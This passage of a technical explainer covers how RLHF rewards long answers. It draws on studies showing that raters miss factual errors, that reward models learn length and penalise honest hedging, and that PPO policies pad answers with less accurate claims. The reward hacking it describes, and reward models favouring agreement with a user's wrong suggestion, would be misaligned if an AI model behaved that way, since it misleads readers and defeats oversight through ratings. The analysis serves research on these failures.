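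The programmers preferred the human answer 65% of the time and rated human answers 4.41 out of 5 for correctness on average, compared with 3.21 for ChatGPT's. When they preferred ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. That rate partly reflects which questions were used. The researchers drew eight at random, and ChatGPT's answers to five of them were wrong, so someone picking among its answers at random would have chosen a wrong one 62.5% of the time. The 77% also comes from only about 20 choices.

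People who know a subject can catch errors that others would not think to question. Sachdeva, Song and colleagues (2024) hired young graduates in seven fields to mark errors in long answers, some written by GPT-4 and some by Reddit users. One Reddit answer about nuclear weapons called uranium "a fairly rare element". The expert marked this as false and cited the World Nuclear Association. Most readers would probably have accepted it, since it sounds plausible and fits the rest of the answer.

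But these experts often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Their agreement averaged 0.36 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. It ranged from 0.59 in law to 0.01 in physics, though the figures for individual fields are rough because each had only about 15 pairs. Some of this disagreement must be about taste rather than facts. An expert's preference is still a single overall judgement, so hiring experts does not by itself produce a label that reflects accuracy.

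Experts are also expensive. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), a study of false statements in medical text, paid general practitioners $130 an hour. If a doctor needed the 34 minutes per answer that Niwa and colleagues' figures imply, checking one answer would cost about $74.

### Careless raters and careful raters

Lack of effort is only part of why raters miss errors, so developers can't solve the problem just by testing raters' attention and dropping those who fail. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked 124 crowdworkers to find errors in short hotel advertisements by comparing them with the hotels' descriptions. They ran three pilot studies and offered a bonus for good work, but only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, which were obvious planted errors such as a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River.

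These workers had the source text and could have found the answer, but many marked correct details as errors. When experts at the company reviewed 60 of the marked errors, they found that 32 were not errors. This happened more with long descriptions, and the researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail marked it as wrong.

Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers, by contrast, were clearly reading both the prompt and the answers, because they rated the off-topic distractor below the other answer more than 97% of the time. Yet they missed most of the factual errors that the researchers found. The attention checks show only that they noticed when an answer was off topic, which they could do without looking anything up. More attentive workers would therefore have done little better. To catch the errors, the workers needed more time, better sources and, for some claims, more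 knowledge.

The two kinds of mistake also affect training differently. Suppose attentive raters choose one answer over another 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1 in the Bradley–Terry formula. If half the labels come from people clicking at random, the observed share falls to about 62% and the fitted score difference to about 0.47. The reward model learns a weaker preference but still ranks the answers in the same order. If most attentive raters instead prefer the answer with a false statement because it sounds better, the reward model ranks the wrong answer first.

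A majority vote cancels out random slips, but it can hide errors that most people miss. If each rater independently has a 30% chance of noticing a false statement, a majority of three will notice it 22% of the time and a majority of five only 16% of the time. Hosking and colleagues used the most common verdict among several workers, which may explain part of the gap between the crowdworkers and the researchers. Niwa and colleagues instead counted a claim as false if one annotator found evidence that it was false and the other two found nothing either way.

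## Why longer answers contain more false statements

Raters who miss errors in a short answer find a long one even harder to check. A long answer makes more claims, and the extra claims tend to be less accurate than those a short answer would make. Researchers measure this by checking answers one claim at a time.

### Checking an answer claim by claim

Most long answers are partly true and partly false, so researchers calculate their factual precision:

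factual precision = claims that evidence supports / all claims in the answer

FActScore, a method from 2023, automates the calculation. A language model splits the answer into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. "Harrison Ford is an American actor, born on July 13, 1942" contains three: his nationality, his profession and his date of birth. A model then compares each fact with a Wikipedia page about the subject.

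Many true claims about a person don't appear on that person's Wikipedia page. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty might mention that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, which is on the film's Wikipedia page but not on Flaherty's. SAFE, from 2024, therefore runs five Google searches per claim. But it reads only the short snippets in the search results, which can cause errors. It rejected the true claim that the film *City of God* had four Academy Award nominations because a snippet mentioned "75 wins & 50 nominations" across all awards.

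*How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches in a method called BAFE, which checks Wikipedia first and runs a single Google search for each claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Three people with full internet access judged 786 claims from 18 biographies, and the paper treats their majority verdicts as correct when comparing the three methods.

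| Method | Agreement with people | Cost per answer | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 70.0% | $0.02 | 40 seconds |
| SAFE | 84.5% | $0.49 | 29 minutes |
| BAFE | 89.3% | $0.07 | 7 minutes |

All three are far cheaper than the professional annotators used by Niwa and colleagues, who cost about $85 per answer. However, BAFE disagreed with people on about 11% of claims, which is more than the share of claims it usually finds to be false. Its mistakes matter less when comparing short answers with long ones, as long as they are equally common in both. But they may be more common in long answers, which contain more obscure details, because BAFE may fail to find support for these details even when they are true.

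### What happened when GPT-4o wrote more

Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, for biographies of 183 people and descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. They changed only the requested length, from about 100 words to about 500. In the biographies, precision fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For the other subjects it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

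Four percentage points may sound like little, but the loss applies to every claim in a much longer answer. Suppose that an answer makes one claim per ten words and that each claim is right or wrong independently of the others. With n claims and precision p,

expected false claims = n(1 − p)

chance of no false claims = pⁿ

| | 100 words | 500 words | 500 words, had precision not fallen |
|---|---|---|---|
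| Claims | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| Precision | 94.5% | 90.5% | 94.5% |
| Expected false claims | 0.55 | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Chance of no false claims | 57% | 0.7% | 6% |

The long biography contains 4.2 more false claims than the short one. Slightly more than half of these would have appeared even if precision had not fallen, because the long biography makes more claims. The fall in precision accounts for the rest. If the long biography repeats the short one's ten claims with the same accuracy, 10.5% of its 40 new claims are false, nearly twice the rate among the original ten.

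Neither assumption is quite right. In one experiment the biographies averaged about 60 claims after the first sentence, so one claim per ten words is probably too few. Errors also cluster, for instance in biographies of little-known people. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of false claims, but it leaves more answers free of errors than the formula predicts.

At the pace of Niwa and colleagues' annotators, checking the long biography would take two and a half hours.

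### Why precision falls

Zhao and colleagues tested three possible causes, using the biographies.

One false statement might lead to others, because a language model chooses each word based on everything written so far, including its own mistakes. The researchers marked every claim as supported or unsupported and measured how strongly errors were correlated at different distances. The correlation was about 0.1 for neighbouring claims and close to zero for claims further apart.

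They also planted an error in the first sentence, for example by moving Harrison Ford's birth to July 14, 1943, and let GPT-4o continue. Precision in the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%. Across all sentences after the first, it was higher with the planted error (91.2%) than without (90.8%). But later sentences rarely depend on a birthday, and an error about someone's profession might lead to more errors later on.

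Another possibility is that length itself causes errors, because the model has more to keep track of. To test this, the researchers asked for biographies in two parts. The first part covered the person's early life or personal life in 100 to 500 words, and the second covered their career in 200 words. The researchers checked only the second part, and its precision stayed between about 92.3% and 92.8% regardless of how long the first part was.

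The third explanation, called facts exhaustion, is that a model uses its most reliable knowledge first and turns to less certain details as it keeps writing. If so, 400 words on one topic should contain more errors than 200 words on each of two topics. The researchers compared the two conditions, covering the same topics in equal amounts overall in both. Splitting the words between two topics raised precision by 2.25 to 2.86 percentage points. For early life and personal life, it rose from 82.5% to 85.4%. Total length was the same, so the difference must come from how much GPT-4o had to write about each topic.

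For example, in a 100-word answer about the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru, GPT-4o wrote that he became chief justice in Andhra Pradesh in February 2010. In a 200-word answer, it gave the wrong year, 2009.

This is good evidence that running out of reliable facts matters, although nobody directly observed what the model knew. Other results suggest that it isn't the only cause. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) tested models on prompts that each requested several specific facts. Accuracy fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth, and most models did better when asked for the facts one at a time. The prompts specified the facts, so the models couldn't have started with the ones they knew best and then run out.

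Chakrabarti (2026) argues in *Reliability Scales Inversely* that errors spread. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a family of openly available models, the claim after a supported one was unsupported 29% of the time. After an unsupported claim, the rate was 1.71 times as high, or about 50%.

This result is close to what Zhao and colleagues measured, although the two seem to conflict. A gap of 21 percentage points corresponds to a correlation of about 0.2 between neighbouring claims, and they found 0.18 for a Llama model of the same size. If an error directly affects only the next claim, a correlation of 0.2 between neighbours falls to 0.04 between claims two apart. The error rate would then rise over the first few claims and level off, so this effect alone could not explain a steady decline in accuracy over fifty claims.

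Chakrabarti also had a stronger model process the text as a weaker one wrote it. Where their predictions for the next word diverged sharply, Chakrabarti reduced the most extreme differences. The rest of the answer then contained 35% to 74% fewer unsupported claims. This supports the idea that early errors cause later ones, but the correction used the stronger model's probabilities, so some of the improvement may come from that model's knowledge.

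### What the extra length adds

In the worked example, the short biography contains about nine true claims and the long one about 45. Researchers measure this benefit as coverage, or recall, which is the share of the relevant facts that an answer includes. The difficulty is deciding which facts are relevant. As Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, explain, the creators of SAFE used a target number of facts, K, based on the median number of claims in the answers of a group of models. Coverage is then the number of true claims divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The usual way to combine precision P and coverage R is

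F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If K is 50, the short biography scores 0.32 and the long one 0.91. If the reader needs only ten facts, so that K is 10, the scores are 0.945 and 0.950. The long biography still scores slightly higher, even though it contains nearly five false claims and the reader doesn't need most of its true ones. If K is based on models' answers, it also rises as models become wordier.

Jafari and colleagues took their reference facts from web pages and checked which of them an answer included. On 200 questions about a wide range of subjects, GPT-4o mini covered 42.6% of the facts with a precision of 38.6%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about 56% more claims per reference fact and covered 44.4% of the facts, but its precision was only 28.6%. Precision was low for all the models because any claim missing from the retrieved pages counted as unsupported. The other models, which wrote less,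 showed no clear trade-off between precision and coverage. Gemini's extra claims added very little coverage, though length may not be the only reason its precision was lower, since the two models may differ in other ways.

### Newer models and models that search

Chakrabarti tested 11 open models that answer without searching the web and found that accuracy declines over the course of an answer. On one set of questions, about 11% of the largest Qwen3 model's claims were unsupported at the start of an answer, rising to roughly 28% by the end. For the smallest Qwen3 model, the share rose from 63% to about 72%. The larger model's accuracy fell more, but it was still far more accurate than the smaller model at the end.

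Search should help with facts exhaustion, since a model that runs out of reliable knowledge can look up more. None of the 2026 studies described here tested this by repeating Zhao and colleagues' experiment with a model that searches. Most compare different models or different answers, and such comparisons can find longer answers either more or less accurate. In *Legal Research Bench* (2026), models that wrote longer answers tended to be more accurate (rank correlation about 0.7), probably because more capable models also write more, though GPT-5.5 ranked second in accuracy with one of the shortest answers, about 990 words. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested models that answer from retrieved legal texts. GPT-5 made the most claims per answer but had a lower error rate than a small Llama model.

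In *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of AI descriptions of chest X-rays, descriptions containing a false finding averaged 1,297 characters, compared with 402 for those without one. But even if the same share of claims were correct at every length, a description with more claims would be more likely to contain at least one error.

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a fair comparison by varying how much the same model reasoned before answering difficult legal questions. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4.5 cited 1,073 different sources instead of 734, while its share of unsupported claims stayed about the same (44.8% compared with 46.2%). GPT-5.2 also cited more sources when it reasoned, and its share of unsupported claims fell from 46.4% to 25.7%. So a longer answer need not be less precise if the model reasons more before writing it.

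These models answered without search. When Fan and colleagues turned search on, about 30% of Opus 4.5's claims and 38% of GPT-5.2's were still unsupported, averaged over questions on law, research, medicine and coding. For coding, they counted whole answers rather than claims. Search helped the models most with finding real sources. On research questions, the share of GPT-5.2's claims with a faulty reference fell from 28.1% to 6.4%, but in 51.6% of cases the source still did not support what the model attributed to it.

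Errors are much rarer on easier questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes tests in which another model with web access checked each claim. On biographies, GPT-5 with extended reasoning had an error rate of 1.0% with search and 3.7% without it. At 1.0%, a biography with 50 claims would contain half an error on average, about as many as a GPT-4o biography with ten claims in the worked example. This comparison is rough because the two studies used different checkers.

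Even when a model's individual claims become more accurate, longer answers can cancel much of the benefit. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports results on conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its answers contained an error only 3% less often, because each answer made more claims. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports that a later model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut factual error rates by roughly 60% compared with GPT-5.5 Instant. Its answers were also shorter on three of four health tests.

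## How the reward model learns length in place of quality

Raters choose the longer answer somewhat more often than the shorter one, and a reward model trained on their choices can turn this small preference into the main basis for its scores. Singhal and colleagues gave one of the first detailed accounts of this in 2023. *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) also reported that reward models often take a shortcut and score answers as if people simply preferred longer ones.

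### A slight tilt in three datasets

Singhal and colleagues trained reward models on three public collections of preference pairs, starting each time from LLaMA 7B, a small language model from Meta. The labels came from very different places:

- In WebGPT (about 19,600 pairs), human raters compared answers to open-ended questions.
- In Stack (100,000 pairs), the preferred answer to a technical question is the one that got more upvotes on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites.
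- In RLCD (40,000 pairs), nobody judged anything. A language model wrote both answers, and its instructions determined the label. The rejected answer might come from a prompt that ended with "generate unhelpful outputs".

WebGPT is therefore the only collection that shows what hired raters prefer. For each collection, the researchers counted how often the preferred answer was the longer one. They then had the trained reward model score eight answers to the same prompt and measured how closely the scores followed length.

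| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer is the longer one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Equivalent score difference | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The middle row uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert each win rate p into a score difference of ln(p / (1 − p)). For WebGPT this is ln(0.557 / 0.443), or about 0.23. A reward model given only which of two answers was longer should therefore score the longer one 0.23 higher. That is a small difference, well under half the 0.6 gap between Wu and Aji's long, flawed answers and their short, correct ones. Using length to predict which answer raters prefer also lowers the average training penalty only slightly, from 0.693 for pure guessing to 0.687.

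### Why the correlation is so much stronger than the tilt

A correlation of 0.72 is compatible with a win rate of only 55.7%, because the correlation measures how consistently the score rises with length, however small the rise. A reward model that gave 0.001 points per word and ignored everything else would have a correlation of exactly 1. A high correlation can therefore come from a small reward for length if the reward model has learned little else.

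Length accounts for about half of the variation in the WebGPT scores among answers to the same prompt, about 30% in Stack and about 45% in RLCD. These are rough estimates, obtained by squaring the correlation between length and score.

Scores are also more consistent than human choices. If raters pick the longer of two otherwise similar answers 56 times out of 100 and the shorter one 44 times, a reward model that has learned this perfectly scores the longer answer 0.23 higher every time. Its prediction is still accurate, because a difference of 0.23 means a 56% chance that raters pick the longer answer. But the next stage of training uses the scores, and the longer answer always has the higher score.

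Real reward models respond to other features too, so the rule has exceptions. If lengths and scores followed normal distributions, a correlation of 0.72 would mean that the longer of two answers to a prompt got the higher score about 76% of the time. The same calculation gives estimates of 69% for Stack and 73% for RLCD. These estimates are only roughly comparable with the label figures, because the correlations come from answers that a model generated, while the labels come from the original pairs.

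The direction of the effect depends on what the ratings measure. Singhal and colleagues also trained a reward model on ratings of harmlessness, and its scores correlated with length at about −0.3. They find this unsurprising, because short answers, such as refusals, are often harmless.

### What the reward models were confident about

To find out why length took over, Singhal and colleagues followed individual preference pairs through five passes over the training data. For each pair they calculated the reward model's confidence,

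c = R(preferred answer) − R(rejected answer)

and averaged it over every pass except the first. A large positive value means that the reward model confidently agreed with the label, and a large negative value means that it confidently disagreed.

For most pairs, the reward models' confidence stayed close to zero. Even after seeing the same pairs several times, the models had learned little that separated the better answer from the worse one. The share of pairs in which the preferred answer was longer rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually longer in the pairs that a reward model got confidently right. In nearly all the pairs it got confidently wrong, the preferred answer was shorter, and the model had relied on length to choose the other one.

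Part of this pattern is unavoidable, because if scores depend mainly on length, the confident mistakes must be the pairs in which raters preferred the shorter answer. But the reward models could also have made many confident predictions from another feature, such as relevance, which would have weakened the pattern. The pattern was clearest for WebGPT, the collection with human raters.

The accuracy figures are consistent with this. The WebGPT reward model agreed with 61.5% of the labels held out of its training data, only about six percentage points more than always picking the longer answer would achieve. A larger reward model, built on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA 2, was only slightly more accurate, and the researchers didn't report whether it relied less on length.

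### Balancing the data

If the labels' bias toward longer answers causes the problem, removing it should help. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs of answers until the longer one won as often as the shorter one at every difference in length. For example, if raters more often preferred the longer answer in pairs that differed by 20 tokens, the researchers dropped some of the pairs in which the longer answer won until each won equally often.

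They also tried two other changes to the data. One kept only the pairs on which an earlier reward model had low confidence, in case a few easy examples were teaching it to rely on length. The other added artificial pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even one that raters had rejected, beat an answer to a completely different prompt. Each cell gives the reward model's accuracy, followed by the correlation between its scores and length:

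| Training data | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.5%, 0.72 | 70%, 0.55 | 80%, 0.67 |
| Balanced by length | 52.6%, −0.13 | 61.9%, −0.09 | 73.1%, 0.62 |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 58.8%, 0.67 | 59.5%, 0.31 | 77.2%, 0.57 |
| Mismatched answers added | 62.5%, 0.35 | 72.6%, 0.37 | 80%, 0.43 |

Balancing removed the correlation for WebGPT and Stack. However, the WebGPT reward model then did barely better than chance, which suggests that it had learned almost nothing except length. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable, because the test labels still favoured longer answers and the reward model could no longer use that. Having fewer pairs to learn from may also have lowered its accuracy. On Stack, the balanced reward model still did clearly better than chance, so reward models can learn something besides length when the data contain it.

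For RLCD, balancing hardly changed the correlation, possibly because longer answers in this collection also differ in other ways, such as being more detailed. A reward model that learned to reward detail would still give longer answers higher scores, even if length no longer predicted the label.

Dropping the easy pairs left most of the correlation in place for WebGPT and RLCD, so a handful of easy examples can't fully explain it. Adding mismatched answers worked best, roughly halving the correlation for WebGPT and reducing it by about a third for the other two, with no loss of accuracy. The added pairs had nothing to do with length, but they gave the reward model something else obvious to learn, which was whether an answer addresses the question. This supports the view that length dominates partly because the reward model can learn so little else from the original labels.

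### Features that only accompany quality

More careful raters would not necessarily solve this. Suppose raters care only about completeness and never make mistakes, and the more complete answer is the longer one in 60% of pairs. A reward model that can detect length but not completeness will fit these ratings best by scoring the longer answer about 0.41 higher. More data would only make its estimate of that number more precise.

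Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, prove a more general result of this kind for a simplified class of models. They identify two ways that training on preferences picks up an irrelevant feature. Roughly, preferred answers may contain more of the feature on average, or the feature may tend to occur together with something that matters. Thornley, Semendinger and Moya (2026), in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, stress that the problem persists even with unlimited data and no mistaken labels. Lamparth and colleagues make the related point that many different reward functions explain the same choices equally well, so the choices alone may not show whether length matters in itself or only accompanies something that does.

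The difference appears when someone changes one feature of an answer and leaves the rest alone. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to add one of five features to answers: wordiness, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. One short answer said that exercise "improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress". In the wordy version, "strengthens muscles" became "muscular fortification through resistance training". For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs of answers, and the paper compared their majority verdicts with reward models' scores.

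Averaged over the five features, having more of a feature had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's, so people slightly disliked what the reward model rewarded. The features differed widely, and length was not the worst case. Jargon shows the amplification more clearly. In a sample of the reward models' training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, that answer was preferred 54.4% of the time, a tilt about as small as WebGPT's towards length. Yet when the researchers isolated jargon, the reward models favored a different answer from the human majority on more than half of the pairs. In ordinary data, jargon may often come with expertise, but the reward models kept rewarding it after the rewriting had separated the two.

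### Newer reward models and padded answers

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to avoid it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested five openly available reward models to see how well this works (*One Bias After Another*, 2026). One, based on the language model DeBERTa, dates from 2023. The other four are recent and include the top-scoring model on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

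The researchers used school maths problems, because one can lengthen the solution without changing whether it is correct. For each problem, a Llama model produced a wrong solution and a correct one of similar length, on average 184 and 171 words. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much wordier, at 477 words on average. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the wrong one:

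| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution wordy |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% |

When the correct and incorrect solutions were about equally long, the DeBERTa model did no better than chance. Padding the correct solution raised the model's accuracy to 83.7%, but this can't be because it had become better at judging the maths. It would presumably have favoured a padded wrong solution just as strongly.

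The four newer models had the opposite problem. They often scored a correct solution above a wrong one, but did so less often when the correct one was padded. The AllenAI model scored the short, wrong solution higher in 44% of cases. Penalizing padding is reasonable, and the rewriting may have added mistakes that deserved a lower score. But a reader who needs the right answer would rather read 300 extra words than get a wrong one. Fein and colleagues conclude that trying to remove the bias towards length can create a bias against it.

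Newer reward models don't all penalise length in general. When the researchers had them score 64 answers each to open-ended requests, three of the four still gave slightly higher scores to longer answers. The correlations between length and score were 0.07 to 0.13 for the three Skywork models and −0.06 for the AllenAI model. Singhal and colleagues measured far higher correlations, 0.55 to 0.72, in a similar way but with different prompts and answers.

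*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger preference for length with a harder test. It used 1,000 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena in which the voter chose the shorter answer and the other was at least 1.3 times as long, with at least as much formatting. Five reward models agreed with the voter only 32.8% of the time on average. A small Skywork model, from the same series as three of the models that penalised padded maths, agreed 22.9% of the time.

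These percentages overstate the bias, because the researchers selected only votes for the shorter answer. Some of those votes will have been careless or a matter of unusual taste, and even an unbiased reward model would score the longer answer higher in those cases. Another test in the same study doesn't depend on individual votes. It uses pairs in which the answer the benchmark marks as better is written more plainly than the worse one. The five reward models identified the better answer in 26% of general chat pairs and 41% of maths pairs, where guessing would give 50%. So current reward models may favour or penalise longer and more elaborate answers, depending on the model and the kind of question.

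### The penalty for admitting uncertainty

Reward models are more consistent about expressions of doubt. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model gave plain statements an average score of 4.03, statements with phrases that stress certainty 0.82, and statements with phrases that express doubt −1.86. Human raters also tended to reject answers that expressed doubt, but they had no particular preference for emphatic certainty.

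Fein and colleagues tested this on questions with known answers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possibilities in this order:

1. correct and direct
2. correct but hedged
3. wrong but hedged
4. wrong and direct

A modest penalty for hedging a correct answer is consistent with this order, since a correct answer helps readers more when it sounds sure. But a reward model should still score a hedged correct answer above a confident wrong one, and these models often didn't. Hedging the correct answer lowered their accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points, with drops ranging from 9.4 points for DeBERTa to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged correct answer above a direct wrong one only 46.3% of the time on MMLU, a test of academic and professional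 knowledge, and 26.5% of the time on maths questions.

When a direct and a hedged version contained the same wrong answer, the reward models usually scored the direct one higher. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher in only 2.4% of cases, compared with 37.6% for DeBERTa. Only the AllenAI model scored the hedged wrong answer higher more than half the time, and only on a set of general-knowledge questions, where it did so in 62.6% of cases.

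The penalty for hedging also depended little on whether the reward model could answer the question itself. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on MMLU questions where it ranked the direct answers correctly, and 98.6% of the time on questions where it ranked them wrongly. Training on these scores would do almost nothing to teach a language model to express doubt when it was likely to be wrong.

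### Removing a bias from a trained reward model

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove such biases without retraining. Before a reward model outputs a score, it represents the whole answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged h over many wordy solutions and over many concise ones, subtracted the second average from the first, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, that points from concise towards wordy. They call it a probe. To remove the bias, they subtracted the part of each answer's h that lies along p:

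h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here α sets the strength of the correction, and α = 1 removes that part completely. Reward models usually compute the score as w · h + b, where w and b are fixed numbers learned in training. The correction therefore changes the score to

new score = old score − α(p · h)(w · p)

The term p · h measures how strongly the answer shows the pattern, and w · p measures how much the score depends on it. If the score doesn't depend on wordiness, w · p is zero and nothing changes.

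When the correct solutions to the maths problems were wordy, the correction raised the AllenAI model's accuracy from 56.2% to 75.5% and Skywork-Qwen-8B's from 71.0% to 81.4%. DeBERTa's fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the level of guessing, because it had been distinguishing the solutions only by length.

A probe for hedging worked even better, reducing the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 percentage points to about zero. With this correction, Skywork-Llama-8B's scores also favoured hedged answers where its rankings were unreliable, a pattern the penalty had hidden. It scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged one on 65.4% of the MMLU questions it could rank correctly, but on only 33.7% of those it couldn't.

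Removing a direction can also destroy useful information. In another test, the researchers labeled each answer with low, medium or high confidence and checked whether the label that scored best matched the reward model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.35 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Fully removing the confidence directions cut it to 0.13, while removing half left it unchanged.

The method did not reliably remove two other biases, one of which was agreement with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models gave that answer the highest score in 24% to 63% of cases, even on questions they got right without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement had inconsistent effects. On maths questions, it increased the AllenAI model's agreement with wrong suggestions from 75.6% to 88.7%. Its agreement with correct suggestions, on questions it otherwise got wrong, fell from 96.3%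 to 27.6%. The effects were probably inconsistent because the reward model represents the two kinds of agreement similarly. A simple classifier could separate wordy from concise solutions almost perfectly in four of the five models, but it could not reliably separate agreement with a correct suggestion from agreement with a wrong one.

The other was a preference for the writing style of particular language models. All five reward models gave somewhat higher scores to text typical of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.37. Style depends on many features of a text and is hard to separate from its content, so no single direction captures it.

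## How training pushes the policy towards long, partly false answers

A reward model's biases affect readers only through the policy trained on its scores. A simple calculation shows when that training favours adding claims that may be false.

### When an extra claim pays

The calculation is an illustration with invented numbers, not a description of a real system. Suppose that each extra claim in an answer raises its rating by v, because raters like detail. The claim is true with probability p. If it is false, a rater notices with probability d and then takes c off the rating. On average, the claim changes the rating by

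v − d(1 − p)c

so adding it pays whenever v is greater than d(1 − p)c.

Suppose each claim is 90% likely to be true and raises the rating by v, while each error that raters notice lowers it by c = 12v. If raters notice every error, an extra claim lowers the rating by 0.2v on average, and training would teach the policy to leave it out. If they notice only 30% of errors, the same claim raises the rating by 0.64v on average. Raters would have to notice about 83% of errors to remove the incentive to add such claims.

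The formula also gives the lowest probability of being true at which a claim still pays, which is 1 − v/(dc):

| Share of errors raters notice | Average gain from a claim that is 90% likely to be true | Lowest probability of truth that pays |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.20v | 92% |
| 83% | 0 | 90% |
| 30% | +0.64v | 72% |
| 10% | +0.88v | 17% |

The last column matters because a model eventually runs out of facts it is sure of. If raters noticed every error, a model that started with its surest facts would stop at claims that are 92% likely to be true. If they noticed 30% of errors, it would continue until claims were 72% likely to be true. Missed errors therefore make answers longer and the added claims less accurate.

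Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers found factual errors in about a fifth as many answers as the researchers did, which suggests that d is roughly 0.2. The ratio of c to v is harder to estimate, but Wu and Aji's ratings give a rough idea of dc, the average penalty for a false claim when raters miss some of them. A minor error lowered an answer's rating by 17 Elo points, while 50 extra words raised it by 121, or about 24 per claim if there is one claim per ten words. On those figures, adding a claim would raise the expected rating even if the claim were certain to be false. If the answers made twice as many claims, each would add about 12 points and would raise the expected rating if it had at least a 29% chance of being true. These errors were minor, though, and a difference of 17 points in a small study could easily be off by a lot.

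The calculation also treats every claim separately. Real readers get tired of long answers, and a rater who notices one error may distrust the rest. Both effects would limit how much padding raises the rating.

### How a small gain becomes a habit

Suppose that 1% of the starting policy's answers contain ten extra claims of this kind, that v is 0.1, and that raters notice 30% of errors. Each claim then adds 0.064 to the reward on average, and ten add 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would pick the padded answer over an otherwise equal one only 65% of the time.

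With β = 0.1, training to the optimum multiplies the odds of a padded answer by exp(0.64 / 0.1), or about 600. The odds rise from 1:99 to about 6:1, so padded answers go from 1% of all answers to about 86%. On average, one of the ten extra claims in a padded answer is false, and about two thirds of padded answers contain at least one false extra claim. The share of all answers with such a claim therefore rises from less than 1% to about 56%.

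If raters noticed every error, the ten claims would lower the reward by 0.2, and the same training would cut the share of padded answers from 1% to about 0.14%. The two cases differ only in how many errors the raters notice.

The example assumes that the reward model can't detect which of the ten claims are false, so it gives every padded answer the same score. A reward model that could detect them would push the policy towards accurate padding. With β = 1, the share of padded answers would rise only from 1% to 1.9%.

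In practice, training moves towards this optimum gradually, and its first steps may improve the answers. According to *Lecture 9* of the RLHF Book's online course, optimising a proxy typically improves the true objective early in training and then makes it worse. Wang and colleagues suggest that this happens because length, an authoritative tone and similar features are easier to produce than better reasoning, so a strong optimiser shifts towards them.

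### What PPO learned from three reward models

Singhal and colleagues measured how much of the increase in reward during PPO came from longer answers. They trained policies on the WebGPT, Stack and RLCD reward models, whose scores already correlated closely with length. They then sorted answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward in each group before and after PPO. Answers in the same group have nearly the same length, so any increase within a group must come from something else.

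| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Increase in reward | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Share of the increase not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

On WebGPT, answers more than doubled in length during training, and they scored almost the same as equally long answers had before training. On Stack, answers were already close to the maximum length the researchers allowed, so the policy could gain less reward by writing more.

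For WebGPT and Stack, few answers from before training were similar in length to those from after it, which makes the comparison less reliable. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison with a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the WebGPT answers to 120 tokens on average. The share of the gain not due to length was then 15% for WebGPT, 57% for Stack and 19% for RLCD, so length still accounted for most of the gain on WebGPT and RLCD.

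They then removed the reward model altogether and rewarded length alone, using

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|

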